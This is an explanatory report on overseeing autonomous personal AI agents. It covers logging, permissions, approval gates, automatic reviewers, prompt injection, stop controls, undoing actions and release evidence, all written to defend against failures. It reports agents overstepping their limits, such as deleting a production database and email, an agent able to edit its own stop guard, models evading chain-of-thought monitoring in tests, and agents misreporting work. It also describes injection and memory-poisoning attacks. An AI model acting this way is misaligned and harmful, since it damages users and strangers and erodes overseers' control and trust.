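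These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it usually conceals its reasons. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and in other tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, the results show that a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence than it used to be, and OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

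The reasoning of future models may be even harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about its looped Transformer design. They feared that other companies would develop the design further and eventually build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

Readers also tend to trust an agent's words too much. When Dai and colleagues asked models to explain a run and cite their evidence, the models overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of that evidence came from something other than the agent's own statements.

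An investigator can check a stated reason against the other fields in the log. If the agent claims that the editor's email prompted the invoice but never opened that email, the reason is false or at least incomplete. A stronger test is to rerun the same model on the saved context, with and without the email, while blocking all real tool calls. If the agent proposes the invoice in 18 of 20 runs with the email and 17 of 20 without it, the email probably made little difference, even if the agent gave it as the reason. Repeated runs are needed because the same context can lead to different actions. The test works only if the log includes the full context and the same version of the model is still available.

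### How a recipient can identify the sender

People outside the organisation usually have only the message itself to trace an action. The email to Pike came from an agentvillage.org address, linked to the project, and ended with a notice that the sender was an AI system whose conversations were public by default. That is more than many agents disclose, but the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", not the name of the organisation that had set the goal and provided the account. Some people blamed Anthropic as a result.

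Technical standards mostly identify agents to other software. The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), an early version of the draft with the minimum fields, requires every agent to have a unique identifier that stays the same for as long as that identity exists. IDPro's *Assembly Required* treats agents as ordinary running programs so that existing identity standards can apply to them. A mail server or a bank could check such an identifier automatically, but it means little to an editor reading an invoice.

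An editor needs the name of the agent, the person or firm responsible for it, and a way to reach them. A pseudonym such as MJ Rathbun doesn't provide this information. The message could also include the correlation identifier, such as act-58c1, as a reference number that the owner could look up in every log.

### What European law requires

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. A July 2026 change to the law set the start date for this duty at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

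An agent that sends its owner's invoices probably isn't a high-risk system, while one that screens job applicants could be. The classification depends on the use or product, not on whether the agent acts without being asked. Zhao also notes that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A firm might therefore record events automatically and still be unable to show that a person approved every email. International and European bodies are preparing more detailed standards for AI logs, but neither was final in September 2026.

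### How much to keep

A complete log of a personal agent includes much of its user's mail and calendar, as well as messages from people who never agreed to deal with an agent, so the log itself can become a privacy risk. Audel keeps its conversations with everyone at Laude in a single stream, and it often tells one colleague what it has been doing with another, even though the staff have asked it not to. Willison had to remove people's email addresses from the entries he published.

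*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts the contents of each entry and lets the operator disclose single events to an investigator. *aiAuthZ* goes further and erases the encrypted contents after a set period, but keeps the decision and a hash of the contents. The chain still passes the check after the erasure because it is built from these hashes. But a hash of something short and predictable, such as an email address, can still reveal it, because anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

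Erasure also removes evidence. If the editor complains about the invoice after the contents are erased, the owner can prove that the user approved it but may not be able to find out why the agent thought the bill was missing. The loss is greater for an unprompted action because there was no request to explain it.

Zhao recommends that an outside record, such as the gateway's, contain only what the policy check needs, with limits on who can access it and how long it is stored. The owner could keep the trigger, permission, call and result for years, since they reveal fairly little, and store the full context separately for a few months. A longer period makes sense for actions that affect strangers, who may not discover what happened until much later.

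## What the agent may do without asking

A user who asks an agent to send an invoice also gives it permission to do so. If the agent notices on its own that an invoice is missing, nobody has given it that permission, so its authority has to come from rules that the user or the company behind the agent set beforehand. Some of these rules are sentences in a prompt, which the model may misread or lose. Others are part of the harness and apply regardless of what the model writes.

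### The rules for dots

OpenAI's rules are strictest while a dot is looking for things to do. During this proactive research, the dot may read connected sources and save private notes, according to the company's privacy and safety help page, as quoted by Search Engine Journal. The research tools cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins, or control a browser or computer. Users can write Custom Rules about what their dot does independently, but neither these rules nor the dot can lift the limits on research.

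Other rules apply when the dot is about to act on what it has found. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that a dot starts with built-in rules for when to act alone and when to ask. With Custom Rules, the user can let it take some actions on its own, require approval for others and block the rest. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also lists "a separate check before dots act". According to Tom's Guide, when an action could affect the user's accounts or share information, this check compares it with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements.

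| Rule | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| App connections | Which apps the dot can reach | The user |
| Limits on research | No messages to others, changes through plugins or browser control while looking for work | OpenAI |
| Built-in and Custom Rules | Whether the dot acts alone, asks or leaves the action alone | OpenAI sets the defaults, and the user can add to them |
| Separate check | Actions that affect accounts or share information | An automatic reviewer |
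| Reserved actions | Sensitive steps such as changing a password | Always the user |

A dot can carry out its own initiative without asking, as long as the action falls under a permission the user has already given. For example, a user who lets the dot move internal meetings by itself has approved an unknown number of future changes, including some for reasons that nobody anticipated at the time.

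The limits on a dot depend on the kind of work it is doing, not on whether the user is away. Search Engine Journal notes that scheduled checks follow different rules from proactive research, and that a dot can operate its own browser and cloud computer during assigned work. A job the user has scheduled for three in the morning presumably counts as assigned work.

OpenAI has since expanded what dots can do with permission. In December, Ortiz reported that Plus subscribers in the United States were getting Wallet, a feature for completing purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval, and that dots could now sign in to websites through password managers. According to Engadget's launch report, a dot can use a saved password without the model receiving it.

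### What read-only research leaves open

The limits on research prevent the worst outcome of a foolish idea that a dot has at night. If a dot wrongly concludes that a magazine owes its user money, it can write this down, but it can't bill the magazine until it leaves research and satisfies the other rules.

The dot still reads the user's private data, perhaps more of it than the user expects, because dots share their app permissions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Someone who connected a mailbox months ago to ask ChatGPT an occasional question may find that an agent now searches it without being asked. The mailbox also contains messages from people who never agreed to this. Chaco Prensa, citing TechCrunch, mentions similar criticism of Meta's Muse for the profiles it builds of users' relatives and friends.

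If the user disconnects an app, the dot can no longer read it but keeps the private notes it has already saved from it. At launch, users could not view or edit individual memories, and in December they still could not delete them one by one. To delete any, they had to reset the dot, which also erases its conversations and scheduled tasks.

A wrong note can do harm long after the research that produced it. Suppose the dot records in March that a client prefers to pay in cash, not realizing that the client was joking. It might then include cash payment in a contract it drafts in June. The user assigned that work and allowed the tools used for it, and nothing in the contract would lead them to suspect a mistake from an unprompted search three months earlier.

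Even an agent that can only read an account can disclose what is in it. Shane Mac, the head of a startup, gave Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceXAI, read-only access to his bank accounts. He had a second Grok Bot for work, linked to his company's Slack. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* recounts how an employee alerted him that his savings balance, the building costs of his house and his Netflix charges had appeared in a team channel. The agent had confused chat groups with similar names. The read-only restriction prevented it from moving Mac's money, but applied only to the bank, and the agent could still reach his colleagues another way.

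With dots, the restriction to reading during research also depends on OpenAI's tools, which prevent the dot from changing files. According to Chaco Prensa, dots did not accept read-only access to cloud drives, so users had to grant broader access to connect one. If OpenAI's tools failed, the drive would accept changes that read-only access would have blocked.

### Permissions that reached further than users thought

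Muse also asks its users for permission, but one click can approve far more than the action they are looking at. Matt Robb, a technology YouTuber, asked Muse to help him sell some things on Facebook Marketplace, and later complained that it had given out his home address. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that he then found Muse had put the pickup address in a template for its replies, and that he had ticked "allow always" when he meant to allow a single message. The agent then sent the address to everyone who had made him an offer.

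Muse stayed within its permission. Robb expected it to check with him again, but his click had removed that check. His mistake is easy to make because the two options have the same effect on the first message and differ only later, when the user may no longer be watching.

In a second case, it isn't clear whether the user gave permission. Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., discovered that the Muse app on his Mac had copied his text messages, although he was certain he had refused. David Singleton, a Meta executive, replied that the app copies messages only for users who choose this. Engadget's report doesn't establish who was right. Aten argues that the design would be at fault even if he had unknowingly clicked on something, because people should not be surprised by such access. His argument seems sound for an agent that starts its own work, since the user may not be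 present when it first uses a permission.

An approval step can also fail because it covers only one way of taking an action. Annica Benning, who works in communications, used an agent from a startup called Instinct. She had returned a swimsuit and asked to see alternatives. The agent chose a bikini and sent her a link to approve it. She says she never did, but the agent bought it anyway. She explains in Mint that the agent sends approval links for credit card purchases, and this one used store credit. Benning had thought the approval step would protect her against any unwanted purchase.

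ChatGPT has a similar division. A purchase through Wallet requires the user's approval and a biometric check, such as a fingerprint. However, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* notes that a dot can also make approved purchases with payment details the user has saved on a shop's website. The article therefore recommends one spending rule for every payment method.

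### A rule in the prompt and a rule in the harness

Tom's Guide suggests seven rules that users can give a dot in ordinary language. They include never buying anything without explicit approval, drafting emails without sending them, and asking before cancelling a service. Under one rule, a budget is a limit and does not authorise the dot to spend. The article also warns that telling a dot to respect the user's privacy doesn't restrict what it can read.

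An instruction to ask first works only if the model receives, understands and follows it. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent reportedly deleted a researcher's email after losing such an instruction. An instruction can be lost when the harness shortens older history to a summary, as Headlong does, because a summary of several hundred emails can easily omit one sentence from the beginning. The model is then left with the task of tidying the email but no instruction to ask before acting.

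A model can also break a rule it has been given. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to the model behind dots. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that an OpenAI safety executive explained that the new model "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization".

The harness can enforce the same rule without relying on the model's memory:

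```
before running a tool call:
    if the tool deletes email
       and no approval covers these exact messages:
        hold the call and ask the user
```

Losing the instruction would now make little difference, because the harness would hold every deletion the model requested. A developer can go further and leave out the deletion tool. Similarly, administrators of firms that use dots can separately turn off the cloud browser, network access and use of the cloud computer.

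Enforced rules are only as good as the list of actions behind them. The check above would miss a deletion through the mail service's website, just as Instinct's approval link missed store credit. Software also needs a condition that it can test, and many of the things users care about are hard to put that way. Several of the rules from Tom's Guide have one part that a harness could enforce and another that needs judgement:

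| Rule for the dot | What the harness could enforce | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Don't buy without approval | Hold every call to a payment tool | Whether a click on a web page will start a paid subscription |
| Draft emails but don't send them | Withhold the tool for sending | Whether the draft promises too much |
| Keep personal details out of messages | Refuse access to the app that holds them | Which details are sensitive for this recipient |
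| Send nothing that isn't urgent between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. | Hold notifications during those hours | Whether a message is urgent |

It therefore makes sense to use enforced rules for the few actions that would do serious damage, and to leave tone and timing to the prompt. A user who puts every rule in the prompt should expect the agent to break one occasionally, and should consider how much harm that would do. An unwanted message at nine in the evening is a nuisance, but a deleted mailbox may be impossible to recover.

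Custom Rules fall between the two. If a user writes one in ordinary language, a model has to decide whether it applies to a given action. This can be a separate model that is given the rule again for every action, so it can't lose the rule in a long conversation, though it can still misunderstand it.

### Why people approve without reading

An approval gate holds an action until a person or an automatic check allows it. According to the help page of Todoist, a to-do list service, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm each change to the list. Todoist can't turn this off because the request comes from ChatGPT, but users can set how often ChatGPT asks.

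When a person must approve an agent's actions, the protection depends on that person's attention, but most requests give them little reason to look closely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from use inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a confined area where the agent may work freely. The other 720 would each have required a person's approval, and an automatic reviewer rejected only seven of them.

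At ten seconds each, the 720 questions would take a person two hours and cover about 100 harmless actions for every one that the reviewer refused. After the first 50, a user could reasonably conclude that the answer is always yes, and may keep clicking without checking anything. An approval step like this can be worse than none if other people believe that somebody examined the action.

Users who tire of the questions also look for ways to stop them. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval requests make Codex less secure, because frustrated users switch to its Full Access mode, where the environment enforces no rules. Muse's users can similarly stop the questions for one kind of action by choosing "Allow always". OpenAI has an interest in this argument because its agents are worth more when they can run for hours undisturbed, but it is still plausible that an extra question can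 reduce safety overall.

The agent's question also needs enough detail, because a user can't sensibly answer "Allow the agent to send email?" without knowing which email. Tom's Guide's rules require the dot to get approval for the exact wording and recipients of a message, and to state the full cost of a purchase, including tax, shipping and recurring charges. Robb might have noticed his address if Muse had shown him each finished message with its recipient. But detailed questions take longer to read, so they work only if the agent rarely asks.

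### An automatic check in place of the user

To reduce the number of questions, OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code has had an auto mode since March that also replaces many approvals with an automatic check. In Codex, a separate agent takes over the user's role at the edge of the sandbox:

```
for each action:
    if the sandbox allows it: run it
    else if the reviewer approves: run it
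    else:
        refuse it
        the agent finds a safer way, or stops and asks the user
```

In the snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and stopped and asked after the other three. The user would therefore have been interrupted three times instead of 720 times with manual approval, a reduction by a factor of 240. Trębacz and colleagues give a factor of roughly 200 for actual use.

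An approval rate of 99% doesn't measure how many dangerous actions got through. Suppose that ten of the 720 actions were dangerous. A reviewer that approved 713 and refused seven could have missed only three of the dangerous ones, or all ten if it refused only harmless actions. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review performed well in tests with dangerous actions, and most use of the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI now runs in this mode. Its popularity with staff is evidence that it rarely gets in their way, but weaker evidence about what it misses.

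These numbers also can't be applied to a personal assistant. A coding agent works mostly on copies of files in a confined folder, which is why 93% of the actions needed no review. An email to an editor can't be confined this way, because it affects someone else as soon as it is sent. The reviewer would therefore have to judge a larger share of an assistant's actions.

Unprompted actions are also harder for the reviewer to judge because it has no request to compare them with. It can check them only against the user's standing rules, which may not cover, for example, an email to a stranger. If they don't, the sensible default would be to ask the user.

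### The complaint that dots asked too often

Early users of dots criticised this default because it was so conservative that the assistant constantly asked for permission. Alexander Embiricos, who leads OpenAI's product team for businesses, acknowledged the criticism in an interview at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference. Chaco Prensa reports that he said OpenAI would adjust the settings and also needed to build "super granular" controls.

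The first change came with the December release. In its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), OpenAI describes a dot that is "less likely to ask for permission you've already given" but still checks before important actions. The company presents this as an improvement in the dot's judgement, alongside following instructions and remembering how the user likes to work.

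Whether that is an improvement depends on what an earlier approval covers. A user who approved an invoice to one magazine in March may be glad if the dot sends the April invoice to the same address without asking, but might object if it billed a different magazine or doubled the amount. Tom's Guide recommends the narrowest reading, in which approval of one message never covers the next. OpenAI is just as strict in its desktop app, where, according to its help page, ChatGPT asks for confirmation immediately before it sends sensitive information to a website, even if the user has already approved the site or the task.

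Finer controls could let the dot ask less often without having to guess what the user would allow. A user might permit invoices of up to $500 to existing clients and require approval for everything else, and the harness could check this. But many users will not write such rules until something has gone wrong. A dot could propose a rule after the user has approved the same kind of action several times. The user would then make one deliberate decision about future cases instead of carelessly approving each one.

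### When incoming text becomes an instruction

All these rules assume that the agent is trying to do what its user wants. Prompt injection can undermine this assumption. An attacker puts text where the agent will read it, and the model takes the text as an instruction. In an example from OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, the agent is researching on the web when it comes across a comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a malicious site.

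The attack is possible because the model receives the user's request, the developer's prompt and a stranger's comment all as text in one context. It has only its training and some markers to determine which of them to follow. Some harnesses make even these markers less clear by labelling outside notices as user messages.

An agent that starts running when an email arrives is especially exposed to attack. Anyone who knows the user's address can start a run by sending an email, whereas an attacker who posts a malicious comment has to wait for an agent to read it. The email's sender also chooses when the run happens and supplies the first thing the agent reads. The user may be asleep, and has made no request that would make a strange action stand out. A note such as "please confirm the delivery by forwarding your last invoice" looks much like the ordinary business that a personal agent is supposed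 to notice and handle.

Limiting an agent's tools reduces the damage an attacker can do. To steal the reset code, the attacker needs an agent that can both read the mailbox and send data out. During proactive research, a dot can read the mailbox but can't send messages or control a browser, so it should have no direct way to send the code to the attacker. Blocking every way to send data is difficult in agents with more tools. Even opening a web page can leak data, because the address the agent requests may contain it.

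A dot can still save a note while it researches, and that note could contain the attacker's text. For example, an email might claim that a supplier has changed its bank account. The dot records the new account number, and two weeks later the user asks it to pay the supplier. The attack needs only a false fact, so it can work even if the model doesn't obey any instructions in the email. The user would be approving a payment they wanted to make and would have no reason to check the account number.

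Tom's Guide advises users to tell their dot to treat instructions in emails, websites and documents as untrusted, and cautions that OpenAI's own protections don't eliminate the risk. The advice is worth following, but it is another rule in a prompt, and an attacker can argue in an email that their instruction is an exception.

### Keeping track of where information came from

OpenAI's desktop app follows a stricter principle, under which instructions from a website can't authorise ChatGPT to share information. Only the user can. To enforce this in software, the harness has to know which information came from the user and which from outside. It can attach a label to each piece of text when it arrives and keep the label with whatever the agent makes from it:

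```
when text arrives:
    label it with its source         # user, contact, stranger, web page

when the agent saves a note:
    give the note the labels of everything it drew on

before a payment or a message:
    if the account or the recipient comes from an outside source
       and the user has not confirmed it:
        hold the action and show the user that source
```

In the supplier example, the new account number would keep the label "stranger" in the dot's notes. When the user asked for the payment, the harness would hold it and show that the number came from an email two weeks earlier, from an address the user had never written to. This is much more useful than only asking whether to pay the supplier, because it shows the user the one detail that might be wrong.

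The second step is difficult because a model combines everything in its context, and the harness can't reliably trace a sentence in a note to the email it came from. The cautious solution is to label the note with every source in the model's context. But after a night of reading mail, nearly everything the agent writes would count as coming from strangers, and it would have to ask about nearly every action. Users would soon approve these requests by habit too.

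Developers can avoid part of this problem by splitting the work between two model calls. The first call, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in a short form with the sender, the date and the amount due. Ordinary code checks that each field has the right format. The second call has the tools but receives only the form, so an instruction hidden in the email never reaches the call that could carry it out. The harness can also trace each field to its source. However, the agent can act only on what the form has room for, so it would miss an editor's remark that the fee will be higher next time.

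Labels also don't show whether an email is honest. The agent usually learns about a forgotten invoice from an outside message, and the editor's address in it is probably correct. An agent that distrusted all outside information could take almost no useful initiative. The agent can reasonably run a search or write a draft in response to an outside email, and ask the user to confirm only when the email also determines where money or private information will go.

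## Limits, undoing and the evidence needed before release

An agent may misjudge what its user wants, and a permission may cover more than the user realised. In either case, the damage depends on what the agent can reach, how long it can keep acting, and whether anyone can undo the result. An operator can set limits on an agent without predicting what it will do, which helps when the agent chooses its own tasks.

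### A container or a whole machine

Headlong's default container serves as a sandbox on any computer with Docker, a program that isolates software. The agent can reach only the folders and credentials its operator has provided. Laude runs Audel without this protection, on a dedicated virtual machine. A bad command could destroy everything on that machine, and Audel could misuse the credentials stored there (a key for the language model and some tokens for chat services).

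The chat tokens would still be a risk in a container, because an agent that holds a token can send messages from inside it. A sandbox therefore works only if it limits the agent's credentials as strictly as its access to files.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its database this way in April 2026. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided on its own to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. That single call deleted the live database and the backups on the volume in nine seconds. The agent evidently had access to Railway beyond the test copy to which its task was confined.

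### Caps on spending and messages

A spending limit works best when it is set at the model provider, where the agent can't raise it. For Audel, a daily limit of $60 would leave room for its usual background thinking. If a faulty loop spent $2 a minute, the limit would stop it within half an hour. This limit covers only model use, so an agent that buys things needs a separate limit at the bank or card company.

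A cap on messages limits how many people an agent can bother before someone notices. On the first day of the AI Village's week of kindness, two of the agents sent 35 emails between them. If each could have written to only five strangers a day, they would have sent ten. But a cap would not prevent a single harmful message, such as the article attacking Scott Shambaugh.

### Loops that may never end

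Most agent frameworks let developers limit the number of turns, steps or retries in a run. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether developers use these limits properly. It defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which model calls, tool calls or handoffs between agents can repeat without an effective limit. A loop that ends only when the model stops requesting tools has no effective limit, because the model may keep requesting them.

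The researchers built a program, IAL-Scan, that reads an agent's source code without running it:

1. It translates code from eight frameworks into a common description of model calls, tool calls, stored text and limits.
2. It connects these parts in a graph and looks for cycles.
3. For each cycle, it checks whether repetition could run up costs or keep adding to the stored text, and whether a limit covers the whole cycle.
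4. A language model filters out candidates that look harmless, and two researchers independently inspect the rest.

The program extracted 340 candidates from 6,549 public projects. The filter reduced them to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects (0.7% of those examined). In one of these projects, an assistant published by NVIDIA, the code responded to an empty reply from the model by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again. The code didn't limit the number of attempts, and each one lengthened the stored conversation and made the next call more expensive.

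The true number of flawed projects is probably higher. Hou and colleagues found seven more failures when they checked the alerts of two other methods. When they repeated the analysis, the language model filtered out some of the confirmed cases. But they found the flaws in code, not by observing agents running out of control, so the study can't show how often such loops occur in use.

A limit can also be in the wrong place. For example, a limit on a helper's turns doesn't restrict how often the main agent calls the helper. Always-on agents such as Headlong, whose loop is endless by design, have a similar problem. If each run is limited to 20 model calls and a new run starts every 160 seconds, the agent can still make 10,800 calls a day, so it also needs a daily limit.

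### A stop the agent can't disable

Audel accidentally stopped itself three times, twice during an experiment with a second identity it had created. Laude then added a guard, but it also blocked legitimate attempts to stop other agents until Audel narrowed the rule. An overly broad guard can therefore remove a control that people need.

Audel's repair also shows that it could edit the guard. It used this access to make the rule more accurate, but it could also have deleted the rule. Such access may be acceptable for a guard against accidents, but an emergency stop has to work even when the agent's code is faulty or the model tries to continue, so it should run on another machine or account that the agent can't change.

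Ending the agent's process isn't enough. A stored timer may start it again, and the separate program that sends its emails may continue with those still in the outbox. A complete stop would need to do roughly this:

```
stop(agent):
    revoke its email, payment and chat credentials
    pause the program that sends from its outbox
    cancel its timers and refuse new triggers
    end its process and any copies it has started
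    revoke its key for the language model
```

When operators stop an agent, they should revoke its credentials first, because these let it affect other people. They should test the stop control on a working agent before relying on it. After a stop, they need the action log, since the agent may have cancelled one booking and not yet made the replacement.

### What people can undo

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify actions that change something according to how far people can undo them. A reversible action has an exact inverse. For example, deleting a new file undoes its creation. A compensable action has no inverse, but another action can lead to an acceptable result, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. An irreversible action, such as settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data, has no remedy, or only one that is far too expensive.

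Researchers disagree about how to classify email. Zhai and colleagues count it as compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for several agents working at once, classifies external email as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, also treat any intended disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message.

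The disagreement is partly about different emails. A correction can fix an invoice for the wrong amount, but it can't undo the disclosure of the user's bank balance. To classify the action, the harness therefore has to check the recipient and the content as well as the tool's name.

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for calling an action restorable. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the agent or its user must be able to restore that state without outside help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. PocketOS failed the second condition because it depended on Railway to recover the data.

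Developers have to prepare to undo an action before the agent takes it. In *CoAgent*, each tool has a part that saves whatever the undo will need, a part that acts and a part that reverses the action. A tool would save a copy of a database before deleting it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a model may make up a remedy if it has to work one out afterwards. Such preparation is uncommon in research on these agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of 435 works.

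Undoing an agent's edit can also destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, then edited a different paragraph themselves, and then restored the copy from before the agent's edit. This erased the later work in all four versions of the test. Removing only the agent's change preserved the later work. When both edits affected the same line, the software left the file unchanged so that a person could decide. If a user discovers an unprompted edit after a week, restoring last week's file could therefore erase work done since then.

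The share of irreversible actions depends heavily on whether one counts tools or uses. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools, of which 203 can change something, and gave 115 of those a draft label of irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 tools with suggestions from an AI system, he agreed with only 75 of the draft labels and mostly chose a more serious class for the others. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through Anthropic's public interface are irreversible, which would be about 8,000 actions in its sample of nearly a million tool calls.

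### A delay before the action takes effect

Nobody can recall an email from a stranger's mailbox, but a user can cancel one that hasn't left yet. The harness can create this opportunity by holding each message in the outbox for a while:

```
when the agent wants to send an email:
    save it in the outbox, to be sent in 30 minutes
    notify the user

when the time is up:
    if the user has cancelled it or stopped the agent: discard it
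    else: send it
```

A delayed email goes out unless the user stops it, whereas an approval gate holds it until the user agrees. The delay therefore suits messages that are probably right, and it helps only if the user has a real chance to look at them. A thirty-minute delay at three in the morning offers almost no protection, so the harness should start the countdown when the user is normally awake, with a different rule for urgent messages.

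The same method works for deletion. The software can hide a file or database immediately and erase it later. After the PocketOS incident, Railway restored the data and broadened its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out deletions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The delay has to apply to every deletion method, including the direct calls that agents use.

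The user also needs to know which actions can't be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes an interface that previews what an undo would restore and marks the steps that the undo can't reverse. Without those marks, a user might press "undo" and assume that a payment had been refunded.

### What 300 trials without a failure can show

Suppose an agent has only prepared invoices so far, and its operator is considering letting it send them. The operator runs 300 trials, and the agent makes no mistakes. If the trials are independent and each has the same probability $p$ of failure, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The upper limit for $p$ at 95% confidence is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

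$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05, \qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

The trials can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%, though the agent may be much better than that. At 20 actions a day, a 1% rate would mean one failure every five days. The rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same limit.

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures at 20 actions a day |
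|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | About two a day |
| 300 | 1% | One every five days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every 50 days |
| 22,000 | 0.014% | One a year |

One failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. How low this limit needs to be depends on the action. A misplaced reminder every five days is a small annoyance, but a wrong payment that often would be unacceptable. Capping the number of actions also helps. At a 1% failure rate, an agent allowed to send only two invoices a day would fail about once in 50 days.

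### Why real trials provide weaker evidence

The calculation assumes that each trial provides new information. Developers often run the same scenario several times, and an agent that handles it correctly once will probably do so again. If the 300 trials were ten repetitions of 30 scenarios, and the repetitions always had the same result, the operator would effectively have only 30 trials and a limit of 9.5%. Waghmare and Sufi point out that the 64 observations in their tests of undoing covered only 16 types of scenario.

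An agent with a lasting memory also makes mistakes in use that are related to each other. If it saves the wrong address for a client, every later invoice to that client may go to the wrong address. Most tests avoid this problem by starting each task afresh, which is why Laude considers them a poor fit for persistent agents.

The trials may also be easier than real use. Developers can include only the problems they have thought of, while real mailboxes contain misunderstandings, private jokes and emails from attackers. For unprompted work, nobody has a list of future tasks to sample fairly, because the agent will choose them.

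An agent's decisions depend on its harness as well as its model, so a successful test of the model alone doesn't establish that the agent is safe. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) therefore records whether a developer's safety evaluations cover the agent or only the model. Test results also become less relevant when the developer changes the model, the prompt or the tools.

Finally, reviewers have to notice the failures. If they catch only half, 300 apparently clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%, rather than 1%. Checking the agent's closing report isn't enough, because agents sometimes report work they haven't done.

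An operator can get more realistic evidence by letting the agent prepare real actions while a person decides whether to carry them out. The harness records which drafts the person sends unchanged, corrects or rejects. But a freelancer who sends two invoices a month would need more than 12 years to collect 300 cases. A company can combine results from many users, though the average may hide poor performance for someone with unusual work. Drafts that people approve without reading would count as successes, so the company should also look for later complaints and refunds.

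### Releasing one type of action at a time

An operator doesn't have to decide whether to trust the agent in general. Waghmare and Sufi divide actions into five classes and give each a default policy. The examples here are illustrative:

| Class | Example | Default policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading the user's calendar | Act alone |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify the user |
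| Compensable | Booking a ticket with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a budget the user has approved |
| Hard to recover | Changing who can open a shared folder | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Sending private information to an outsider | Never act alone |

Under this policy, good test results wouldn't be enough to let an agent send invoices by itself, because an invoice discloses information to an outsider. That seems too strict for a routine bill to a regular client. The user could instead extend the agent's freedom in stages. The agent might start by drafting invoices privately, then send them after approval, and later send small ones to existing clients after a delay and within a daily cap. Each stage would provide evidence for the next, but only for the same type of action, so a hundred correct invoices would show little about whether the agent should answer a complaint.

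The operator should also decide beforehand what would move the agent back a stage, such as a serious failure or a new model. Advancing the agent too quickly risks more than the mistake itself, since users may lose trust after a single overstep.

Anthropic's data from Claude Code suggest that people already give agents more freedom gradually. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Over time, users also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns at around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

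The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable reading of the same figures, emphasising that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Their rate of interruptions nearly doubled, but they still let more than nine out of ten turns run without one. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may have harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using the product, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

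The data measure what users allow, not whether it is safe. They also come mostly from programming, where people can test the result before releasing it. A user can interrupt a coding agent while watching it work, but can't interrupt an assistant that sends an email at night. The delay before sending would have to give the user a chance to intervene.

### Whether any agent should be fully autonomous

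Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue against building agents free of human control. They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first, the model only produces an output. At the second, it chooses between paths in a program; at the third, it selects tools and their inputs; at the fourth, it decides whether to continue with further steps. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and they call the system fully autonomous if it can do so beyond constraints that people set in advance.

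Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows with the control people give up. Errors build up over several steps, and individually harmless actions can combine into something dangerous. At lower levels of autonomy, developers determine which code the agent can use, so they can block contact with outsiders, for example. An agent that writes its own code might find a way around the block. The researchers see benefits in partial autonomy but no clear benefit in full autonomy, so they want people to keep some control through reliable override systems, along with new methods to verify that agents stay within their limits.

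They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports having a person in control, but without independent information that person might have believed the alarm.

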